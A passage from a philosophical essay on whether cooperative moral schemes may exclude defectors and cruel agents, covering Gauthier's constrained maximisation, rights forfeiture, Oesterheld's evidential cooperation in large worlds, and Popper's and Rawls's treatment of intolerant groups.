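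- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to spot him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

Every other meeting ends without cooperation and pays 1/3. A constrained maximiser has a chance rp of cooperating, which gains her an extra 1/3, and a chance (1 − r)q of losing her 1/3 to a cheat. She can expect

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser has a chance rq of exploiting someone, which gains him an extra 2/3. He can expect

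1/3 + 2rq/3.

She does better than he does when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Dividing by rq and rearranging gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

Gauthier's general formula, which Esmaeili reproduces, gives the same result. With u′ for the payoff without cooperation and u″ for the payoff from mutual cooperation, it requires p/q to exceed

(1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Substituting 1/3 and 2/3 makes the first fraction 2 and the second (1 − r)/r. The first is what a cheat gains by exploiting someone, divided by what an honest player gains by cooperating. The second reflects the risk of meeting cheats, which grows as honest partners become rarer.

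| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.33 |
| 9/10 | 2.11 |

In Gauthier's example, half the population are constrained maximisers. They cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and avoid exploitation in four-fifths of their meetings with cheats. So p/q is 2/3 divided by 1/5, or about 3.3, which is just high enough for constrained maximisers to do better than cheats. By the formulas above, constrained maximisers can expect about 0.41 and cheats 0.40.

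Cooperating with everybody is never advantageous in this model. Two people who do so always cooperate with each other, so p is 1, but any defector can exploit them, so q is also 1. Their ratio is therefore 1, which is too low however many cooperators there are. In one-off meetings with no later penalties, people benefit from cooperating only if they refuse to cooperate with defectors.

The model leaves out the case where a constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and defects while the other cooperates. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds this accidental exploitation to the argument. With the payoffs above, it does not hurt constrained maximisers as a group, since the two players average 1/2, more than the 1/3 each would get if both refused to cooperate.

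### Is it rational to keep the agreement?

Franssen still thinks the argument fails as an account of how rational people would choose. The formulas hold the rest of the population fixed while one person decides what kind of agent to be. That assumption fits a newcomer joining a population of simple rule-followers, but not two rational people who are both still choosing.

Mintoff makes a similar objection. Gauthier held that when people decide whether to cooperate, each must consider that the others are responding to him. It seems inconsistent to drop this requirement when they choose a disposition. Gauthier could answer that nobody literally chooses a disposition, and that the choice is only a device for showing which one is better to have. Mintoff doubts that this helps, because the comparison still treats everyone else's disposition as fixed.

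The argument also has a gap even when everyone can see everyone's disposition. Suppose Ann and Ben will each cooperate only if they expect the other to. Both know this, but each may wait for the other. One could define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but Mintoff objects that this is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when the other player has moved first. Ann could recognise that trait in Ben without already knowing what a constrained maximiser is.

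A disposition can also be worth having but foolish to act on. Carlsmith imagines that an eccentric pays you ten million dollars to acquire a disposition to tear out some of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You should probably take the money. But when your roommate later shouts it over her jigsaw puzzle, tearing out your hair seems silly. The Foole can say the same about keeping his promise once his harvest is in. Gauthier needs to block this argument. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier held that once someone has acquired the disposition to act morally, it is rational for her to act on it towards others who share it.

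Some critics think this contradicts the basic logic of game theory. Sugden disagrees in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. He takes the payoffs to describe what a player would prefer if he were the only one choosing, which leaves open what a rational player should do when others are choosing too.

Sugden sees constrained maximisation as a form of team reasoning, in which players ask what they should do together. In his example, two footballers have a 10% chance of a goal if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right and no chance otherwise. Neither has a reason to go right unless he expects the other to. If they ask what the two of them should do, the answer is obvious. (Gauthier himself stopped describing rational cooperation as constrained maximisation in an essay of 2013.)

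These doubts matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to convince the Foole, but they matter less for exclusion, because the farmers in the valley do not have to prove that raiding is irrational before they stop trading with the raider.

Some goods are harder to deny to defectors than others. A merchant can turn away one customer, but a town cannot switch off its lighthouse for only the ship whose owner didn't pay. Similarly, a taxpayer who suspects some of his neighbours of evasion cannot withhold the benefits of his taxes from only them. For goods like these, people need fines or prisons, which use up some of what they gain by cooperating.

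Gauthier's rule also has agents judge one another by their dispositions. A constrained maximiser refuses to deal with anyone she takes to be a cheat, even someone who has never had the chance to cheat. This is ordinary caution in one merchant, but if everyone does it, a person may lose access to nearly everything without having broken any term, which goes beyond what the reply about defectors was meant to justify.

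### Power, threats and people with little to offer

Carlsmith objects that, on Gauthier's view, the consideration people get depends on their power. In his example, two men called Big and Little can each create one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If they cooperate, each gets two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. Big is an egoist, so Gauthier's theory gives him no reason to cooperate, even though Little has broken no agreement. The less Little can offer, the smaller the gain for which Big will burn him. If Little can give Big only 1.1 days, Big will do it for 1.2.

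Little's friends might protect him, but his safety then depends on whether anyone powerful happens to care about him. Groups can treat outsiders in the same way. Koons (1994) argues that coalitions within a population raise new problems about whether justice is rational. If seven farmers can run an irrigation ditch without the eighth, they may do best by being scrupulously fair to one another and dividing his land among themselves.

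Skill at deceit also matters, because the better a cheat hides what he is, the higher q becomes and the less reason he has to be honest. Carlsmith points out that someone might then have moral status in relation to a clumsy con artist but not to a skilled one.

He also worries that if the parties start bargaining from whatever each can seize by force, the strong have a reason to rob and threaten the weak first. Gauthier tried to prevent this with a rule he called the Lockean proviso. Roughly, it forbids people from improving their own position by leaving others worse off than they would have been with no interaction. Under this rule, a man who beats his neighbour into digging his garden cannot demand payment for stopping.

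This seems fair, but Carlsmith doubts that a selfish bargainer has to accept it. Little can refuse to deal with anyone who ignores the proviso, but Big can also refuse to deal with anyone who insists on it. Gauthier argued that rational people would not carry out threats that hurt them as well as their victims. Yet he also expected them to keep agreements even when cheating would benefit them more, so it is unclear why they could not commit themselves to threats too. Carlsmith prefers Gauthier's other reason, that threats leave both sides worse off, so people might commit in advance to not making them if others do the same. Koons also criticises Gauthier's choice of starting point, arguing that defining fairness is essentially a coordination problem.

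The proviso still doesn't protect people who can offer nothing, because it applies only between agents who mean to cooperate. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit. He tried to include future generations by pointing out that each generation overlaps with the next and can cooperate with it.

Other contract theorists have more to say to Little. T. M. Scanlon holds that a contract covers only part of morality, so our reasons not to torture a deer can come from elsewhere. In Rawls's theory, the parties don't know who they will be, so Big would have to consider that he might be the one in the fire. Gauthier can't give either answer, because he wanted to derive morality from each person's own aims, and his bargainers know who they are.

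An inclusive objective can distinguish a raider, who broke the terms of cooperation, from a newborn, who never had the chance to keep them. If we owed consideration only to agents who could repay it, both might have no claim on us. The objective can instead give both moral weight from the start and let misconduct reduce only an agent's access or say in decisions. Locke's theory is partly similar, since his offender begins with rights and loses some of them by what he does.

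### Which rights does a wrongdoer forfeit?

Locking someone up normally violates his rights, so a defender of prisons must explain why the state may do it to a burglar. According to the forfeiture theory of punishment, the burglar has lost the right that would otherwise forbid it. Christopher Heath Wellman defended this view in *The Rights Forfeiture Theory of Punishment* (2012). He argued that good results alone cannot make punishment permissible, because equally good results would not permit the same treatment of an innocent person.

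A. John Simmons argued in *Locke and the Right to Punish* (1991) that someone who breaks rules that others keep has taken an unfair advantage, and so cannot fairly demand the full protection of those rules. Christopher Morris argued in *Punishment and Loss of Moral Standing* (1991) that wrongdoers can lose some or all of their moral standing, meaning their claim to just treatment. Losing all of it would be alarming, because nothing would then rule out cruelty towards a prisoner.

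It may be better to say that an offender forfeits rights of at most comparable importance to the one he violated than to say that he forfeits that same right. Forfeiting the same right works for a kidnapper, whom the state may imprison, but it works badly for a torturer, whom nobody should torture, and for a penniless thief, who has no property to take. Comparable importance limits how severe the punishment can be without fixing its form, so the state can use something milder if that is enough. The loss should also have some connection to the term he broke. For example, neighbours may cut off water to a farmer who never helps to dig the ditch, but they may not burn down his barn.

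When an agent loses a right by breaking the terms of cooperation, the loss has to last for an appropriate time. If a thief lost his right to liberty for good, the police could justly lock him up again on the day he left prison. If he got it back as soon as the theft was over, nobody could justly punish him. One answer is that he regains the right after a fitting punishment.

Exclusion for protection may need to last a shorter or longer time than exclusion as punishment. The fence is useful for as long as the raider would go on raiding, whatever punishment the last raid deserved. Hobbes's advice about pardon suggests restoring access if the offender can give security for the future. For example, the raider might leave its weapons with the farmers, or trade at the gate for a season before they let it in.

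Who may act on the forfeiture also matters. If the burglar has lost his right to liberty against everyone, a stranger who had never heard of the burglary could shut him in a cellar without wronging him. Locke thought anyone could punish an offender where there was no government, though only the victim had a right to reparation. But he thought that people who form a political society hand over their power to punish to the community, so the stranger would have no authority to shut anyone in a cellar. A public process also gives the accused a chance to show that the neighbours have the wrong man.

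### Losing access without losing moral weight

An agent can lose a right while the interest that the right protects still matters. If the raider has a right to enter the market, the farmers have a duty to let it in. When it forfeits that right, their duty ends and they may shut the gate. But they still need a reason to shut it, such as the harm the next raid would do. They can count the raider's welfare in full when they weigh that harm against what it would lose.

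In the valley, whether the raider's welfare still counts can decide whether the farmers fence it out or kill it. With the fence, each of the three farmers has 9 and so does the raider, for a total of 36. Suppose that poisoning the raider took fewer resources than building the fence, and left each farmer with 9.5 and the raider with nothing. If the raider's welfare still counts, the total with poison is only 28.5, so the fence is far better. If it doesn't, the farmers compare only their own totals, 27 with the fence and 28.5 with poison, and they kill the raider to gain half a unit each.

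The raider can keep a claim to what it needs to live, even behind a fence. If it could not feed itself there, the farmers could give it food, as a warden feeds prisoners, without letting it back into the market.

Forfeiture also helps when the raider gains so much from robbing the farmers that maximizing total welfare would require them to put up with it. A contract theorist can still let them build the fence. The farmers owed the raider trade as part of a peace that it then broke, and it cannot demand that they leave the gate open, however much it gains from robbing them. Building the fence lowers total welfare, but the farmers are not treating a unit of the raider's welfare as worth less than a unit of their own.

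A strict utilitarian cannot give this answer, because under strict utilitarianism nobody has a basic claim to trade that they could lose. To protect the farmers in this case without giving the raider less moral weight, an inclusive objective would have to respect some claims even when overriding them would raise total welfare.

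## Can a compromise among value systems leave out non-cooperators, and what of cooperators with cruel aims?

Gauthier's constrained maximisers have to meet before they can cooperate, since each must judge what kind of person the other is, but superrational cooperators never have to meet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983, after trying a game on his friends and colleagues. Oesterheld uses a simplified version of the game, in which twenty people each get a letter asking them to reply C or D without talking to one another. Anyone who replies C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and anyone who replies D adds $5 to their own. Each cares only about their own money.

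If everyone replies C, each gets 19 × $2, or $38. If everyone replies D, each gets $5. But D pays a player $5 more than C whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with twenty players.

Suppose the letter adds that the organiser picked the twenty because they think alike about odd problems. A player's reply can't cause anyone else to reply the same way, but it is evidence of what the others will do. Let p be the chance that any other player replies C if she does, and q the chance that he replies C if she replies D. She can expect $38p from C and $5 + $38q from D, so C is better whenever p − q is more than 5/38, or about 0.13, which doesn't require the players to be copies of one another.

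Many people reject this argument. On the causal view, which standard game theory shares, a player should consider only what her reply will cause, and D always earns her $5 more. Oesterheld agrees with Hofstadter and adds a premise from physics, that the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but want different things, though we can never contact most of them.

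He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can reduce it by 1 more unit, or she can create a happy society full of art and science that distant agents would value at 100. One of those agents may live in a world with plenty of art and much misery that this agent could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each has a reason to serve the other's aims, because doing so makes it more likely that the other does the same.

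Oesterheld proposes that cooperators all maximise one weighted sum. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows mathematically that they must do this to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Suppose one cooperator gives a unit of art the same weight as a unit of relief from suffering, while another gives art three times the weight. At the margin, the first could make one more unit of art by giving up one unit of relief, and the second could provide three more units of relief by giving up one unit of art. If both did so, there would be as much art as before and two more units of relief, a gain they missed by using different weights.

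### The rule for leaving agents out

A superrational cooperator has a reason to keep cooperating with those who can't return the favour, though people usually stop. In one of Oesterheld's stories, advisers tell the leader of a civilisation to destroy a much weaker one and take its resources. The weaker civilisation can't help or harm him. But he doesn't know whether a stronger one will some day face the same choice about his own people, and if he shows mercy, that is evidence that leaders who think like him will too. Superrationality therefore gives some protection to Little, whom Gauthier's theory left at Big's mercy, as long as Big can't be sure that he is the strongest.

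Oesterheld does allow one exclusion, of agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. His argument has four steps:

1. A cooperator's choice of whom to help is evidence of how similar reasoners will choose.
2. If she leaves out every agent that doesn't cooperate superrationally, she should expect similar reasoners to adopt the same rule.
3. That rule never excludes her, because she does cooperate superrationally.
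4. She also loses no help from the agents she leaves out, since they don't decide as she does, and she saves what she would have spent on them.

A narrower rule that also leaves out agents whose values she finds ugly fails at the third step. If she adopts it, similar reasoners will probably look for restrictions that suit them, and some of these may exclude her. Oesterheld thinks that even searching for a rule that favours us at other cooperators' expense gives us reason to expect them to do the same.

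The rule resembles the defenders' reply to the critics of inclusive objectives, but it also excludes agents who haven't defected. An agent that has never heard of superrationality has broken no terms, yet its utility function drops out of the sum, so it loses its moral weight in the objective as well as access. A newborn and a deer are both non-cooperators in this sense, and the compromise takes account of them only as far as some cooperator cares about them. Many cooperators may care, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

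Even a willing cooperator may get nothing from the compromise. Oesterheld invents a species called the Namuhs, who reason superrationally but care only about other Namuhs and can't exist under our laws of physics. We have no way to help them, so their values make no difference to what we do.

Deceit is less useful here than it was among Gauthier's bargainers, because agents who can't observe one another can't reward a convincing show of goodwill. An agent that makes only a half-hearted effort also has evidence that others are doing the same.

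### How much correlation is enough?

Suppose two players can each either keep an amount c or give the other player an amount b. Write P(C|C) for the chance that the other player gives if you give, and P(C|D) for the chance that he gives if you keep. You can expect P(C|C) × b from giving and c + P(C|D) × b from keeping. So you should give when

b > c / [P(C|C) − P(C|D)].

If each player is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, then P(C|C) is 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2. For cooperation to be worthwhile, the benefit to the other player must be more than 1/0.6, or 5/3, times the cost to you. If you have $3 to keep, the threshold is $5. At that threshold, giving has an expected return of 0.8 × $5 = $4, and keeping has an expected return of $3 + 0.2 × $5 = $4.

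| Chance that the other player does what you do | Benefit must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.67 |
| 70% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 55% | 10 |
| 50% | No benefit is enough |

Exclusion is therefore a matter of degree. If an agent reasons somewhat like you, you should help it only when doing so takes few resources and does a lot of good. Oesterheld isn't sure that the result holds in more complicated cases with many agents. He also asks whether superrational cooperators would form clusters according to how strongly they correlate, particularly if agents with the same values correlate most.

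*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) takes up that possibility. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the newer name for Oesterheld's scheme. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AI systems, and probably even advanced ones.

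Buhler (2023) raises a similar doubt in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He argues that accepting the same decision theory isn't enough for two agents to correlate, because they must also revise their beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. For example, a person may react differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who tells her about it, so even two versions of her on different days might not correlate. When two agents do match on all this, he thinks it is probably because they have a common origin, and then they are likely to have similar values as well. He compares them to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which usually have a common ancestor.

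Buhler admits he is relying on intuition, but Treutlein's model shows why the share of like-minded agents matters so much. If Alice compromises, so do the agents who share her values and decide as she does, and she has to count what they give up too. Suppose 99% of the agents whose decisions correlate with hers share her values and 1% have other values. If each agent who shares her values gives up 1 unit of what she wants, each of the others must provide more than 99 units for her to gain from the compromise.

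Alice may also have no idea what the other 1% want. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, says she can still help many value systems without knowing exactly who is taking part. It suggests building advanced AI systems that cooperate with agents whose values differ from their own. Alice could do this without knowing what the others want, but it gives her no reason to think that many agents with other values correlate with her.

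If DiGiovanni is right, the compromise is much less inclusive than Oesterheld's rule suggests. Agents with unfamiliar values would mostly fall outside it, no matter how willing they were to cooperate, and we would mostly fall outside theirs.

### A wider compromise is not always better

Cooperators do not each gain more as others join, even though more agents are then working for their values. Lukas Gloor explains why in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), a post he calls highly speculative. (MSR, or multiverse-wide superrationality, is Oesterheld's name for his scheme.) Suppose each value system has one supporter and all get equal weight. In a compromise of three, each supporter gives a third of her effort to your values, so you get the equivalent of one full supporter. In a compromise of three hundred, each gives a three-hundredth, which still adds up to one full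 supporter.

Compromise can produce gains when several value systems share a priority, or when an agent is unusually well placed to help one of them. With unlimited computing power, agents could find all these opportunities and would do best with a compromise that included every cooperator. But real agents need time to learn what each value system requires, so Gloor suggests that they mostly help the ones they already know, starting with those they can observe on Earth.

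This sounds like the kind of narrower rule that Oesterheld warned against, but it may be safe if everyone follows it. Agents with values alien to ours will also help the value systems they know, so most value systems will get help from someone. The ones at risk of getting no help are rare or hard to understand. Gloor calls their supporters Complicatedists, and proposes that cooperators sometimes pick a rare value system at random and spend time working out how to help it. He also warns that people may think they are following an impartial rule when they chose it because it suits them. If so, they should expect others to do the same.

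Treutlein finds another reason why a compromise might include fewer parties. He models it as a bargaining problem and, for each possible agreement, asks whether some of the parties would do better by making a separate one. In one of his examples, players 1 and 2 can help others at little loss to themselves, but player 3 can't. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to settle such a bargain, maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no agreement.

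| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargain among all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate alone | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Players 1 and 2 gain by leaving player 3 out, even though player 3 has broken no terms. Another agreement among all three would be stable, but it would give them 5, 5 and 3, so player 3 would gain nothing by joining.

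Cooperation can also hurt an outsider. In another of Treutlein's examples, the players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goals. If players 1 and 2 switch to a shared goal, they get 8 each, and player 3 falls to 5 because it no longer benefits from what they did before. All three could agree on 6, 6 and 17, which everyone prefers to no cooperation, but players 1 and 2 prefer their 8. Treutlein proves that games of this type always have some stable agreement if nobody makes threats, but the agreement may leave a party worse off than if no one had cooperated, as it does player 3 here.

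Oesterheld would tell players 1 and 2 that if they exclude player 3, they should expect similar reasoners to exclude them. That gives them a reason to hesitate only if they are in a weak position elsewhere.

### Sadists who cooperate

Oesterheld also describes a version of Hofstadter's game with twenty pure sadists, who enjoy only torturing others. They all reason alike, and the organiser gives them hours with a slave to torture instead of dollars. With the same numbers as before, each sadist gets 5 hours if all twenty defect (100 in total) and 38 hours if all twenty cooperate (760 in total).

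These twenty sadists are each like the cruel man who keeps every agreement. They do just what a good cooperator should do, so nobody can restrain them on the grounds that they are defectors, and the result is 660 more hours of torture. Their victims would be better off if the sadists defected, and Oesterheld says defecting would be the moral choice.

He uses the example to show that a decision theory helps an agent pursue its goals, whatever they are. Values and ways of reasoning may correlate somewhat in practice, but he doubts the correlation is strong. His exclusion rule therefore lets the sadists in. A cooperator who excludes them for their cruelty is using a narrower rule, and has to worry that others may exclude her too.

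Oesterheld warns against "idealising" other agents' values in ways that bring them closer to our own. His warning applies to the hope that sadists would want something better if they thought harder about it. He suspects that many environmentalists would change their minds if they understood how much wild animals suffer. But they could equally say that he would adopt their view if he spent more time contemplating nature, and he wouldn't want them to act on that.

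The Babyeaters, aliens in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), are harder to dismiss than sadists because they are trying to be good. They have far more children than they can feed and eat most of them, even though the children are conscious and suffer terribly. They regard eating them as the core of morality. Among their ancestors, a parent who spared its own young left less food for everyone else, so the others punished it as a defector.

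The Babyeaters want to eat children, but the children's suffering is not their goal, which leaves some room for compromise. Another species in the story proposes that the Babyeaters eat only children who are not yet conscious. Under the same plan, each species would adopt some of the others' values, so humans would have to give up pain and begin eating unconscious babies of their own. Some of the humans would rather destroy an inhabited star system than accept. Pure sadists leave less room for compromise because they want the suffering itself.

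### Are the victims parties too?

The obvious answer to the sadists is that they have left out the slaves, who also have interests even though they are not among the twenty people playing the game. If the slaves belong to the scheme, the sadists are taking what they want from other members by force, and we can call them defectors after all.

Whether the slaves belong depends on how the scheme picks its members. Under Oesterheld's rule, a slave who reasons superrationally is a cooperator, so her utility function goes into the sum along with the sadists'. Equal weights then forbid an hour of torture only if she loses more from it than the sadist gains, a problem Bentham's view shares. But a Babyeater's child and a dog don't reason superrationally, so the rule gives them no weight of their own. Most victims of cruelty may be like them.

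We could instead count anyone who can suffer as a party to the compromise. That view is reasonable, and an inclusive objective starts from something like it. But it is a moral premise, and the sadists can reject it without being mistaken about how to get what they want. If we call them defectors because they hurt people who ought to be parties, we have already decided that hurting those people is wrong, and the argument about defection adds nothing to that decision.

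Superrationality can protect some victims without a moral premise. Suppose two sadistic civilisations may meet, and neither knows which will be the stronger. Torture is worth 1 to the stronger and −5 to the weaker. If the two always decide alike and are equally likely to be the stronger, a policy of torture has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 5, or −2, and a policy of mercy has 0. Even sadists would therefore choose mercy, much as the leader in Oesterheld's story does. But a civilisation that already knows it is the stronger has no such reason for mercy, unless it sticks to the policy it would have chosen before finding out. Sadists also have no such reason to spare a child or an animal that could never be in their position.

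### Do cruel agents have anything to trade?

Superrational cooperation works only if everybody gains from it. Oesterheld gives the example of a queen who cares only about making paperclips and a king who cares only about making staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel the queen turns into staples can't become paperclips, so they would gain nothing by trading. Sadists and people who hate suffering seem even more opposed, since one side wants more of what the other wants less of. If their aims are exactly opposed, no trade can benefit both, and the sadists drop out of the compromise without anyone having to exclude them.

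Few agents have values exactly opposed to those of the others. Oesterheld notes that sadism is probably not the only goal of most human sadists, and that many of them may think their urges are wrong. A sadist who also likes music or money has plenty to trade, so the less purely cruel he is, the more reason the others have to include him.

The argument also covers only trades between sadists and the people who object to them. The twenty sadists in Hofstadter's game gain a great deal from one another, and they could also trade with the queen. She doesn't mind torture, so if an hour of it means making one fewer paperclip and a distant sadist would make her two in return, both gain. The victim is in the same position as Treutlein's player 3, who lost out when the other two cooperated. People who hate suffering could offer the queen three paperclips to leave the victim alone, but they would need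 the steel to make them.

Gloor advises cooperators to give low priority to projects in which supporters of different value systems would harm one another. This advice helps people who hate suffering, because they lose something when a sadist gains, but it doesn't help a victim whom no cooperator cares about.

### Paying for restraint

Cruel agents who also want other things might agree not to be cruel in exchange for them. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) studies trades that people can make because their moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about how farms treat animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but sees nothing wrong with eating meat. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor, and both think the world is better for it. Victoria could also pay people to stop eating meat, if they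 cared more about the money than about the meat.

A compromise could deal with a mixed sadist in the same way, by satisfying his taste for music but not his taste for torture, provided that he preferred this to what he could get on his own. Victoria would still have to know that Paul was keeping the deal, and receipts or a deposit might help with that. She would also have to know that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which no contract can establish.

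Payment also rewards people for being a danger to others. Ord mentions that someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He isn't very worried, because people would stop making such offers if they strongly believed the offers made things worse overall. That may be true of a charity, which can look at the overall effect of its payments, but it is less convincing for a father whose daughter has been kidnapped. He may know that ransoms encourage kidnappers and still pay, since the money saves his own child and the harm falls mostly on other people's children.

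Treutlein gives an example of how much a player can gain by making a threat. Two players get 3 each if they don't cooperate and can get 4 each if they do. But one of them can take an action that would lower his own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 6. If they bargain with this threat as the alternative to agreement, he gets 4.75 and the other player gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would have got without bargaining. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion. He expects threats to matter less among distant agents who can't send any, though he leaves the question open.

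An agent that refuses extortion but accepts fair trades has to tell them apart, and Treutlein points out that the distinction depends on what we take the default to be. Suppose a sadist has tortured people all his life and would go on doing so. If the default is what he would do without an offer, paying him to stop is a fair trade. If the default is that nobody tortures anyone, he is demanding money for something he already owes us. Most people would choose the second default, but they would choose it because they think torture is wrong. A scheme that pays for restraint also gives more to the sadist than to someone who never wanted to torture anyone, who gets no payment under either default.

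### Helping without approving

A superrational altruist could also say that she never claimed the compromise was morally right. She gives weight to other agents' aims because this makes it more likely that they will give weight to hers. She can make a paperclip for the queen without believing that paperclips are good, and she can regard anything she does for a sadist as done in exchange for his help.

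This is a fair description of superrational cooperation, which Oesterheld defends as a way for agents to achieve the goals they already have. But the critics objected that the other members would have to serve cruel members' aims. The altruist replies that she serves those aims without approving of them, which concedes the critics' point. Her reply also means that she can't use the compromise as an account of right and wrong, the way utilitarians and contract theorists use their inclusive objectives.

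The altruist might refuse to do certain things in exchange for cooperation. Ord notes that people whose morality forbids certain acts, whatever the results, can still make trades that don't involve those acts. She could help every cooperator, sadists included, in any way that doesn't involve torturing someone. The sadists would still be part of the compromise, but their desire for torture would get no weight. If one cooperator in a hundred is a pure sadist, and all the cooperators would otherwise have helped her equally, she directly loses at most 1% of that help.

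She may lose more if agents who reason like her also make exceptions, and how much more depends on which rule they follow. If they too refuse only to torture, they will still help with nearly everything she wants. But if their rule is that no agent has to serve aims it finds repellent, they may refuse to serve hers, since sadists probably aren't the only agents who find her aims repellent. Her refusal fits both rules, and she can't work out from decision theory alone which one they will follow.

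## Should a tolerant society tolerate those who would end tolerance?

Unlike distant cooperators, who can only guess which rule others will infer from a refusal, citizens of one country can write their rule down and argue about it. They have to decide, for example, how to treat a group that obeys the law for now but intends to abolish other people's freedom once it has the power. Such a group benefits from free speech, courts and elections, but it isn't a defector until it breaks the rules.

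The philosopher Karl Popper called this problem the "paradox of tolerance" in a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates the intolerant without limit and won't defend itself against them, they will destroy both the tolerant and tolerance itself.

Popper thought a tolerant society should claim the right to use force against intolerant people if necessary, because they may refuse to argue. He imagined leaders who denounce all argument, forbid their followers to listen to it and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols". But he thought suppression "most unwise" as long as others can answer the intolerant with rational argument and public opinion can keep them in check.

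Some writers therefore think that people who quote Popper in favour of censorship misread him. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* argues this and adds that he barely returned to the subject afterwards. Cato Unbound's *Tolerance and the Fate of Democracies* (2020) interprets the note as advice to tolerate even antidemocratic speech at first.

This reading fits the middle of the note better than the end, where Popper says that any movement "preaching intolerance" places itself outside the law, and that we should treat incitement to intolerance as a crime, like incitement to murder. Suppose a preacher tells his congregation that heretics should lose the vote, but is happy to debate anyone who disagrees. Popper didn't say whether the preacher's opponents should argue with him, as the earlier part of the note suggests, or whether he may be prosecuted, as the later part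 suggests.

### Belief, advocacy and act

A society could restrain intolerant people for what they believe, what they advocate or what they do. A man who thinks Catholics should lose the vote may never mention it, may start a newspaper to persuade others, or may stand outside a polling station with a club and turn Catholics away.

Almost everyone would stop him at the polling station, where he is plainly a defector. If the state restrained him for his belief alone, it would have to find out what people think and punish a man who had harmed nobody. The newspaper is a harder case because publishing it is an ordinary use of freedom but may also be a step towards taking freedom away from others. How big a step it is depends on who reads it and what they are ready to do.

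### Rawls's three questions

Rawls discussed an intolerant religious sect in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, and thought his argument also applied to political parties that would suppress constitutional liberties if they came to power. He asked whether the sect may complain if others don't tolerate it, when they have a right not to tolerate it, and for what purposes they may use that right.

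Rawls thought an intolerant sect has no right to complain when it isn't tolerated, because a person can only complain about violations of principles he accepts. A member of the sect might answer that he does apply his principle to himself, since he thinks everyone should obey God and accept the truth. Rawls replied that even if everyone should obey God, it doesn't follow that anyone has the authority to decide for others what God wants. People in the original position, who don't know what their religion will be, could not agree to give anyone that authority.

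But even if the sect has no right to complain, that alone doesn't give others the right to suppress it. A habitual liar has no right to object when someone lies to him, but that doesn't entitle everyone to lie to him whenever they like. Rawls held that denying anyone equal liberty without sufficient reason is unjust, and that third parties can object even if the victim can't. Arbital's answer to Alice has the same gap, because even if she has no right to complain when the builders disregard the selfish part of her, they still need a reason to do it.

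Rawls allowed the tolerant to restrain an intolerant sect only when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. He argued that everyone in the original position would agree to a right of self-preservation, but that nobody has a reason to deny freedom to the intolerant when the constitution is secure. He also expected a weak sect to become more tolerant over time, because people whose liberties a just constitution protects tend to grow loyal to it. This may not happen if the sect is already strong or grows very fast, a case he called a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

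Rawls allows the tolerant to restrain the sect only to preserve equal liberty under a just constitution, not to increase the total amount of liberty. Silencing a thousand sectarians might increase that total if it made a million other people slightly freer, but Rawls rejected this kind of reasoning about liberty, just as he did about welfare.

### Containing unreasonable citizens

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls wrote that doctrines which reject democratic freedoms are probably a permanent fact of life, and that we have the practical task of containing them "like war and disease". Pennanen observes in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls never specified what containing them means. Elsewhere in the book, though, Rawls held that suppressing political speech, even speech that calls for subversion, always suspends democracy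 at least in part, and he would allow it only in a constitutional emergency.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong gave a fuller account in his article *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004) and a later book. He calls a citizen unreasonable if she rejects any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation for mutual benefit, that citizens are free and equal, and that people who reason freely will keep disagreeing about religion and morality. She is also unreasonable if she accepts these ideas but gives other aims priority over them.

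An unreasonable citizen loses some of her say. When the others ask which laws they can justify to everyone, her rejection of equal citizenship doesn't count against a law. But she still has the ordinary rights and benefits of a citizen, so she keeps her moral weight and her general access.

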